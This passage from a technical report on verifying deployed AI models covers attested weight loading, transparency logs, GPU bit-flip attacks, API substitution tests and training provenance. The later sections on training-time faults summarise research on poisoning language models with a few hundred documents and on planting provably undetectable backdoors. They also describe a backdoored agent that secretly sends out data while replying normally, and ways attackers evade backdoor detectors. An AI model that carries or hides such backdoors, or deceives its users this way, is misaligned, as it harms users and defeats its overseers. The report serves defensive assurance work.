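*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses signatures much like these. It hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result, so each answer needs only a few short hashes and a signature.

| What the operator does | Result |
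|---|---|
| Puts different weights on the disk | The loader finds the wrong hash and stops |
| Installs a loader that reports a false hash | The virtual machine's measurement no longer matches |
| Sends the prompt to a cheaper model elsewhere | The other machine can't produce the signature |
| Edits the answer on its way back | The answer no longer matches the signed hash |
| Changes the weights in memory after loading | Every check still passes |
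| Forges the processor's report with a stolen key | Every check still passes |

The operator could also edit a document before the model reads it. Bicakci guards against this in the grant-scoring system by recording hashes of both the applicant's original file and the cleaned-up text that reaches the model. An auditor can then repeat the cleaning and check whether any text is missing. The funding agency also publishes its list of approved hashes in a public log, so it can't change the list after an applicant complains.

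Attested software can also handle quantised weights, whose hashes never match the developer's. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for auditing models in which the TEE quantises the model and signs a statement linking the original hash to the new one. A third party can then accept the quantised version without repeating the conversion.

If the weights are secret, the model's owner sets the measurements that a machine must match to receive the decryption key, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. The customer can't examine the weights, but *Attestable Audit* proposes a certificate that ties their hash to benchmark scores, such as how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a prompt.

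### Public logs of permitted software

Public logs can expose secret versions of an AI service's software, just as they can with firmware.

Apple has used such a log since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company logs measurements of all the code that runs on the service. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. This check is automatic, so users can't forget it as they can with model signatures.

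Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, so phones could rely on a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency and running each release on a Mac. The tools come with demonstration models, so they are more useful for studying the code than the production weights. In its 2024 announcement, Apple said it gives model files the same integrity protection as code, but it promised to publish measurements only for the code. A buyer who wants to know which weights produced an answer should ask for the weights' hashes to be logged too.

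In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on NVIDIA GPUs, as Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. The new servers are in Google's data centres and add Google's Titan security chip to the Intel and NVIDIA protections. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that respond to the weaknesses of attestation:

- Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, which should help expose a report from an unlisted machine.
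- For components that could leak user data, the software attestation relies on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough.

Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run in parallel and that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved.

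PCC's openness has already exposed a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by a researcher at a security firm, describes a bug in the program that sets up each PCC server. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights during start-up and redirect the server's monitoring data. The function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty in the published source, and the hash check on downloaded software was optional. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The researcher found the bug using Apple's public tools, which is a good argument for publishing the software, but the bug also shows that a logged release can be unsafe.

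Because a flawed release stays in an append-only log, phones also need a way to learn that they should no longer accept it. Meta's design for its Private Processing service includes software expiry and revocation. Google had an outside auditor review its similar service, Private AI Compute, before launch. The review took 85 person-days and included the cryptography in Google's transparency log (NCC Group, 2025). Few government agencies could pay for that much expert time on every release, so a shared log with shared reviewers would make more sense for them.

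### When the weights change in memory

The loader's hash describes the weights only at the moment of loading. In *GPUHammer*, published in 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed that one user's program can corrupt another user's model on a shared GPU. The program repeatedly accesses certain rows of memory, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The team produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. A single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

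One bit can do so much damage because a few of the bits in a 16-bit weight store its exponent, which sets the weight's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.137 multiplies it by $2^{16}$, to nearly 9,000, so it dominates the other weights in its layer. The team tested image classifiers, so the figures don't carry over directly to large language models.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) is the main defence. It stores extra bits with each group of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000 it slowed machine-learning work by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs normally have ECC switched on. The agency should check that ECC is still on and monitor the number of corrected errors, because a rise can indicate an attack or a failing chip.

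The Toronto team found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. In 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, attacks developed by two other teams, produced many more flips on GPUs from the same generation as the A6000 and used them to take control of the host computer. GDDRHammer did not work on a card from the next generation, but this is weak evidence that newer GPUs are safe, because the GDDRHammer team had not worked out how that card's memory was arranged.

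All these attacks require running a program on the same GPU, or at least the same machine. Luxembourg's agency could largely avoid them by reserving its GPUs for the chatbot, though a compromised program inside the chatbot's own virtual machine would remain a risk.

An attacker may also leave the weights alone and hijack the GPU code that uses them. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) note in *WarpGuard* that existing GPU integrity checks examine code when it loads, not while it runs. Their system traces the order in which a GPU executes its code and compares this with the permitted paths. It also detects when somebody swaps one approved GPU program for another. They tested it on a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, where it caused moderate slowdowns. A GPU can run the same code in the same order with altered weights, so this method doesn't replace checking the weights.

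### Hashing the weights again

The software can hash the weights in GPU memory again at intervals. It needs a reference taken just after loading, because serving software often rearranges weights and changes their hash. If the model pauses during each check, a model of size $S$, hashed at speed $r$ every $T$ seconds, loses a fraction

$$\frac{S}{rT}$$

of its working time. At an assumed 20 GB per second, 100 GB takes five seconds. Checking once an hour costs 0.14% of the model's time, while checking every minute costs 8.3%. Hourly checks seem affordable, but they could leave altered weights in use for almost an hour and would miss a change that an attacker reversed before the next check.

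Checking a few layers at a time spreads out the work. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for models on users' own devices by looking for a hidden watermark in randomly chosen layers. The TEE picks the layers, so an attacker can't know which ones to restore. The check runs each time the model has produced a set number of tokens, and a late reply stops the model. If each check covers four of 80 layers, 59 checks have a 95% chance of including one particular altered layer, by the formula for sampling chips. If a check runs every 100 tokens, the model will have produced 5,900 tokens by then, which could be a dozen long answers.

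### Testing a model from outside

Many buyers reach a model only through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, and receive no hardware evidence. Providers can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer leading models, in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). In 45.83% of their fingerprint tests, they could not confirm that the model was the one advertised.

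For open models, a buyer can compare the API's answers with those of a reference copy. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*, presented in 2025. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights. Some of these differences may have innocent causes, such as a software bug or undisclosed quantisation.

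Tests that examine only a model's text output often miss small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests needed many queries and failed to detect subtle substitutions, such as quantised versions. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The buyer's best response is to check a random sample of ordinary requests. If a provider diverts 10% of requests to another model and the buyer can reliably spot a diverted one, 29 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

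Some APIs also return the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens, which carry more information than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by requesting a single token at a time and averaging over repeated requests. The method shows that an API has changed since earlier measurements, but not whether it served the right model to begin with. Comparing the API with a copy of the model on different hardware is harder, because the hardware alone slightly changes the probabilities.

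These differences come from rounding. With 16-bit numbers, adding 0.0004 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.0004 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, which is large enough to raise the total to about 1.001. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the GPU model, software and workload. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the two answers may differ from that point on.

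Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues found a way around this in *DiFR*, from November 2025. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed. For each possible token $v$, the model computes a score $z_v$, to which the software adds a random number $g_v$ generated from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest total. The verifier runs the provider's finished answer through a reference copy and measures, in simplified form,

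$$m = \max_v(z_v+g_v)-(z_y+g_y)$$

for each token $y$ that the provider chose. Usually $m$ is zero. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a different model causes larger or more frequent ones. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit quantised models from honest ones almost perfectly: an altered sample scored as more suspicious than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that also uses compressed values from inside the model needed only two tokens.

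*TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues, is another 2025 method based on a model's internal values. The provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token answer. The method made no errors in the team's tests, which covered changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. But a provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, then run the real model on that text to obtain the fingerprint. Checking the tokens against an agreed seed makes this much harder.

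Both methods require the provider's cooperation and a reference copy of the weights. Luxembourg's agency would have such a copy and could recheck, say, 1% of the chatbot's answers on a separate trusted machine. This check would be a useful supplement to attestation because it doesn't depend on the chatbot server's signing keys. A customer of a closed model would need an auditor whom the developer allows to use the weights.

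### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing those weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights much as a hash does, and then computes a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model or trusting Intel or NVIDIA, so a stolen attestation key would not help a dishonest provider.

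The difficulty is that producing a proof takes a long time. In *zkLLM*, from 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kB. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 questions a day would need about 104 machines like theirs running around the clock. A 2025 system, *zkGPT*, took under 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019.

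In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Methods that keep the data encrypted throughout the computation are also several orders of magnitude away from being practical at this scale. A funding agency might eventually pay for a proof in a single disputed case, if it had committed to the weights beforehand and kept the exact input. For everyday chatbot answers, attested loading combined with random rechecks is far cheaper.

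## Looking for faults planted before the weights were signed

Suppose somebody planted a backdoor in Mistral's model during training, and Mistral signed the finished weights without noticing. The agency in Luxembourg would verify the signature, load the signed weights on an attested machine and get a signed record of every answer. All these checks would pass, because they only prove that the agency is running the model Mistral signed. To find the backdoor, somebody would have to examine the model itself or how Mistral trained it.

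### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An outsider can plant a backdoor by getting a surprisingly small amount of text into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

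With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$$

where 1,680 is the average length of a poisoned document in tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would mean about 155,000 documents.

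Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers normally do next. When they planted a different backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, though those backdoors were planted after the initial training.

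Attackers can also poison the later fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether a backdoor works in AI agents that use software tools. Its backdoored agent sent data out when the system date was in 2026, while giving the user its usual reply.

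Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

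Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Let $a$ be the part of the German habit that the model associates with continuing lists, and $b$ the part it associates with the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so training only requires that

$$a + b = 1$$

and tends to put most of the weight on $a$. The model then has little reason to speak German in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists add the condition $a = 0$, which leaves $b = 1$, so the name becomes the trigger.

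The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. In an experiment with examples of cheating on graded tasks, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, and only when the model was given the trigger instruction. Still, an auditor who approves each dataset separately could miss a backdoor that appears when the developer combines the datasets. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

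### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, as long as some standard assumptions of cryptography hold. An efficient test is one whose running time does not explode as the model grows. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

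One of their constructions works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible digital signature $\sigma$, and adds a signature check to the original model $h$:

$$\tilde{h}(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

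A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. Someone with the weights might notice the added signature check, but still could not trigger the backdoor without the attacker's private key.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester with all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

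$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

An honest trainer picks the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and then learns the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer picks each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the classification. Without $k$, distinguishing these numbers from random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems used in quantum-resistant cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with random weights and one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero.

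Large language models have many layers and go through long training after their random start. The theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in such a model from someone with all its weights. The paper also leaves open whether backdoors hidden in random numbers would survive further training, but it shows that a trainer can make signature-based backdoors survive any number of training steps.

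A more recent result favours the tester. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, meaning the responses paired with the inputs. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor only if the model can learn from those examples which inputs trigger it, and a tester with as many examples can then train another model to recognise the same triggers.

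Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret trigger rule depended on one number in a list, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the testers' models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all the numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the testers' models did better than guessing.

The tester still needs examples of the trigger, which are normally the hardest thing to get. The result also doesn't apply to an insider who can edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 method that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that nobody without the key can activate the backdoor. An employee who can write to the weights is therefore a greater threat to a developer than a stranger who plants text on the web.

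### What current detectors find

Microsoft's scanner is among the most practical detectors for open-weight models. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect its output under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, including the trigger.
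2. Pick out fragments that recur in the output.
3. Put the fragments in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, become unusually certain of its next words and depart from its normal answer.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers substantially.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But the last step used one score for backdoors that give a fixed reply and another for those that produce insecure code, so a tester looking for an unknown behaviour would have to decide what to measure.

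*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should still differ on prompts related to the trigger, because the imitation training did not include them. The tester ranks 518 groups of prompts by this difference and reads the top groups. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked near the top. But the researchers had deliberately added a few groups on topics close to the triggers, which made success more likely.

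In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a direct search for triggers that works only if the tester knows which behaviour to look for. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of prompts and counted how often that behaviour appeared. They also put the real trigger on the list, which a tester could not do in practice. Three methods that searched for the trigger without such a list never found it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, so trying them all is impractical.

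*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for reading part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model.

| Detector | Models tested | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, up to 14 billion parameters | The weights and a suitable final score | Found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code ones; no false alarms on the clean models |
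| Haselhorst and colleagues | Eight with backdoors, from several model families | The weights and a clean public model | Ranking scores of 0.40–0.85, against 0.17–0.31 for a random order (a perfect ranking scores 1) |
| Hughes and colleagues | About 800 backdoored, 1 to 70 billion parameters | The weights, the feared behaviour and a list containing the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack |
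| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Two small model designs | The weights | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but 0 of 16 when the attacker adapted |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on them. If a hub scanned 10,000 models, ten of which had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of the ten at Microsoft's detection rate for fixed replies. But a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 clean models.

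False alarms are a serious problem for the direct search too. On one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the real trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false alarms by measuring how strongly each token affected the link between the behaviour and the weights.

An attacker who knows the detector can often avoid it. In the test with no detections, the attacker froze a block of the model while training the backdoor and filled that block with other changes. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where the filling was random noise. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoor they had made, which suggests that Microsoft's scanner could miss it. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one defence among several.

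Internal activations can also reveal a trigger while the model is in use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple classifier trained on a model's activations could distinguish prompts that would activate a backdoor from normal ones. Given one of each, it would rank the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using triggers the researchers already knew.

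An agency could use such a classifier as an alarm, but it is less useful for deciding whether to accept a model, because the tester has no triggered prompts to give it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded in simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Records of how the model was made

Instead of searching the finished model for traces of tampering, a buyer can ask for evidence about each stage of its training. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that collects this evidence automatically. Spoczynski and Melara also designed the Intel method for hashing weights on GPUs. A training stage goes through Atlas as follows:

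1. Atlas hashes everything that goes into the stage, such as the dataset, the code and the starting weights, and checks the hashes against approved values.
2. The stage runs inside a TEE.
3. Atlas hashes the results, adds the TEE's evidence and signs the record with a key generated in the TEE.
4. It stores the record in a public log based on the one Sigstore uses for signatures.

In simplified form, the record of stage $i$ is

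$$A_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{inputs}_i),\; H(\text{outputs}_i),\; E_i,\; H(A_{i-1})\big)$$

where $E_i$ is the TEE's evidence. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace a stage without breaking the chain. A buyer can follow it from the released weights back to the original data, without necessarily seeing the data.

| What happened | What the records show |
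|---|---|
| A cloud company swapped the dataset before training | The input hash doesn't match the approved dataset |
| A contractor skipped the safety training | A required stage is missing |
| An employee edited the weights between two stages | The output of one stage doesn't match the input of the next |
| Somebody poisoned a web page before the developer collected it | Everything matches |
| The trainer chose rigged "random" numbers | Everything matches, unless the records also cover where the numbers came from |

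Atlas increased training time by less than 8% in preliminary tests, which covered only the fine-tuning of two small models, BERT (an early language model) and a model that ranks search results. The prototype relied on Intel's TDX for its hardware evidence and left full coverage of GPUs and support for training across many machines for later. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow the training of a model of Mistral's size. A large developer would also face the 11–24% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for confidential training on eight GPUs.

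Atlas also assumes that nobody physically attacks the TEE, so a developer with a stolen attestation key could forge the records. Even if the keys are secure, the records would list a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents without flagging them. Once somebody discovers the poison, the developer can use the records to identify every model trained on it. Clarke and colleagues' results support recording the complete data mixture for each training stage, because the same poisoned file can have little effect in one mixture and create a backdoor in another.

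Goldwasser and colleagues describe the attack in the last row, which uses rigged random numbers. They point out that a customer could receive proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data and still get a backdoored model. One remedy is for both sides to jointly choose the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its other random numbers. The trainer picks a secret number $a$ and publishes its hash. The customer then picks $b$, the trainer reveals $a$, and they use $H(a \,\|\, b)$ as the seed. Neither side can control the result, and the calculation requires very little computation.

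### Training the model again

A sceptical buyer might want to repeat the whole training run and compare the hash of the result with the signed one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If each of MeluXina-AI's 1,008 GPUs did an assumed 400 trillion useful operations a second, repeating the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take

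$$\frac{6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12})}{1{,}008 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 1.56 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

or about six months, with the supercomputer doing nothing else.

Even then, the hashes would probably differ, because GPU rounding varies with the order of operations. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a tiny difference carries forward and can grow. Developers can force the same order of operations, but this usually slows training and requires the same GPU type, software and division of work. Replacing a failed GPU halfway through could be enough to change the final hash.

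Repeating part of the run is more realistic. Developers save checkpoints during training, so an auditor could start from a randomly chosen one, train to the next and check that the resulting weights match the saved ones within a set tolerance. The auditor would need the exact data, code, random seed and optimiser state (the running averages that help determine each update). Souly and colleagues resumed training in this way for their 6.9-billion-parameter experiments. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the code, checkpoints and optimiser states. A commercial developer would have to give the auditor access to material that it normally keeps secret.

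Suppose a developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints and an employee secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points in the run. About 22% of the intervals between checkpoints would contain at least one poisoned document. An auditor who repeated the training for 12 randomly chosen intervals would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the affected intervals, using 1.2% of the full run's compute. But if the run used 260 billion training tokens, a typical poisoned document would make up only 1,680 of the 260 million tokens in its interval. Its effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the rounding differences the auditor must tolerate. If the poisoned documents were already in the recorded dataset, the auditor would train on them too, and the weights would match.

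## Combining the checks into a decision to accept or refuse

By this point the agency in Luxembourg would have a parts list for each server, firmware measurements, GPU reports, Mistral's signed manifest and perhaps a record of the training. Each result could be sound but describe a different machine or an older version of the model. The agency therefore has to join them into one record and decide in advance which records it will accept.

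### Lists that point to one another

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with software (SBOMs) and now also cover AI models (AIBOMs). CycloneDX can also describe hardware (HBOMs). An AIBOM names the base model, datasets and adapters behind a release. The G7 countries have their own list of fields it should contain.

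An entry in such a list is only a supplier's claim. Hashes link the claim to a particular file and link each record to the next.

| Record | What it covers | What links it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| HBOM | The parts of each server | The hash of each chip's certificate, since nobody can hash a chip |
| SBOM | Drivers, serving software and the virtual machine | The measurement that the virtual machine should give |
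| AIBOM | The model and what went into it | The hash of the signed manifest, $h_M$ |
| Provenance record | How the developer trained the model | $h_M$ as the output, and the hashes of the inputs |
| Attestation result | What a verifier found on the running machine | The chip identities, the measurement and $h_M$ |

If $h_M$ is the same in the last three records, they all concern the same weights. The agency can then sign its decision together with the hashes of everything it relied on:

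$$D = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{HBOM}),\, H(\text{SBOM}),\, H(\text{AIBOM}),\, H(\text{provenance}),\, H(\text{result}),\, H(\text{policy}),\, \text{time},\, \text{verdict}\big)$$

An auditor can later check that nobody has exchanged one of the records or rewritten the policy.

Records can be false even when their hashes match, because a dishonest contractor could write a full set of false records that agree with one another. It helps if different companies sign them. The list of components also has to be complete. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, requires checking that every component listed in a signed SBOM is present in the stated version and that nothing unlisted has loaded.

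### A gate for models

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that a model must pass before it enters a trusted environment, whether for training, fine-tuning or use. The gate looks for two signed sets of claims, both tied to the model's hash. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of the run. The release claims, in a CycloneDX file, cover:

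- the model's name and hash;
- the file format, with pickle and similar formats forbidden;
- any custom code that comes with the weights;
- the results of malware scans and basic tests;
- the permissions the model needs, such as network or file access.

The gate checks the signatures, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It quarantines a model when there is too little evidence to allow or block it. Since few developers of open models seem to sign their releases, a strict gate would probably quarantine most of the models an agency downloads today.

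Tan and colleagues have not tested the gate, but they work through one imagined case in which a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the team then loads the model in an isolated test environment and it tries to open unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on malicious software packages, harmful files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. Their main measure will be the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, so a step would count even if it only produced a warning that nobody acted on. They also acknowledge that scanning files cannot fully detect backdoors.

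### TRACE, a common record of what ran

The gate checks a model before use, and TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for recording what happens afterwards. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing products, started TRACE and developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In August 2026 OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and CoSAI now hosts the technical work.

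The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* describes an AI agent that processes payments. One signed file contains hashes of the model's weights, the rules that limited the agent, a log of its three tool calls and the software's build record. The same file contains the processor type, the measurement of the running software, a verifier's verdict and an address in a public log. The verdict's format comes from IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), which is still a draft.

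A shared format would save a buyer from writing separate software for each cloud. But the sample has gaps that matter for acceptance. Its only hardware entry is for an AMD processor, not a GPU, and doesn't identify a particular chip. The sample also gives the verifier's policy as a web address instead of a hash, so the verifier could later change the policy without changing the record. Version 0.1 supports NVIDIA's H100, but general GPU support is deferred to version 0.2.

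OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said TRACE's move to the Linux Foundation means no single company will define what counts as proof. Neutral governance helps, though most of the companies behind TRACE sell the technology whose evidence it records. The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated build systems can download the same package many times a day.

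### An illustration: 10,000 GPUs and a 1 TB model

The figures in this example are invented, except for measurements given earlier. A buyer receives 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. The 1 TB model fits in one server's memory, so each server will run its own copy.

| Step | Assumption | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the model's signature, hash and claims at the gate | Disk reads 10 GB per second | 100 seconds | Each release |
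| 2. Scan the model for backdoors | One server | 1 day | Each release |
| 3. Test the servers against their parts lists | 10 minutes each, 50 at a time | 4 hours 10 minutes | On delivery |
| 4. Restart and compare firmware measurements | All servers at once | 15 minutes | Each restart |
| 5. Attest processors and GPUs | 5 seconds per server, 25 at a time | About 4 minutes | Daily |
| 6. Release the keys, copy the model to every server and hash it | 1 TB per second in total | About 21 minutes | Each restart |
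| 7. Attest again with $h_M$ in the report, and sign the decision | As in step 5 | About 4 minutes | Each restart |

The first two steps can happen while the servers are still on a lorry. The rest take just under five hours if everything passes. The order matters because each step relies on the one before. A firmware measurement means little until the buyer knows whose chip signed it, and the buyer shouldn't release the decryption key to a machine in an unknown state. The backdoor scan is the least certain entry because a 1 TB model with 16-bit weights has 500 billion parameters, while the largest model in Microsoft's scanner tests had 14 billion.

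Spina and colleagues would skip the separate hashing in step 6 because they consider it too slow for files over 100 GB. They rely instead on authenticated encryption, which detects changes as the server decrypts the weights. But authenticated encryption shows only that this is the file the key's owner encrypted, so an outside auditor would still want $h_M$. Hashing also adds little time here, because each server needs only 100 seconds and can hash the model as it arrives.

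The pass rule is strict. For server $s$, with checks $c_1, \dots, c_k$,

$$\text{accept}(s) = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k$$

where each $c_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a missing result or one that is out of date. All eight GPUs have to pass. Spina and colleagues use the same rule.

### Ten false refusals a day

Suppose that lost messages and busy servers cause a sound GPU to fail its daily attestation 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 GPUs, about ten sound ones fail each day, usually in ten different servers. The pass rule stops all eight GPUs in each of those servers, or about 80 in total. If one GPU really had altered firmware, its alarm would be one of about 11 that day, and after a few weeks of false alarms, staff would probably dismiss it with the rest.

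The buyer can repeat the test automatically before calling anyone. The server loses its keys, restarts and answers a new nonce. If the errors are random, the expected number of sound GPUs that fail twice is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.01$$

per sweep, or one every 100 days. The altered GPU would fail both times, so nearly every alarm that reached a person would be real. Restarting ten servers a day costs less than 0.03% of the installation's capacity.

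Some refusals need a person even if the second test passes:

- A wrong measurement, an invalid signature or a revoked certificate is not a lost message. An attacker might have restored the genuine firmware for the second test.
- A GPU that fails on three days within 90 should come out for inspection. Chance alone would pick out only about one sound GPU per quarter.
- Twenty or more refusals in one sweep suggest a common cause, such as a new driver without published reference values. With random errors this would happen about once in 290 sweeps.
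- A sweep with no first-time refusals at all should happen about once in 22,000. The checking software has more likely stopped working.

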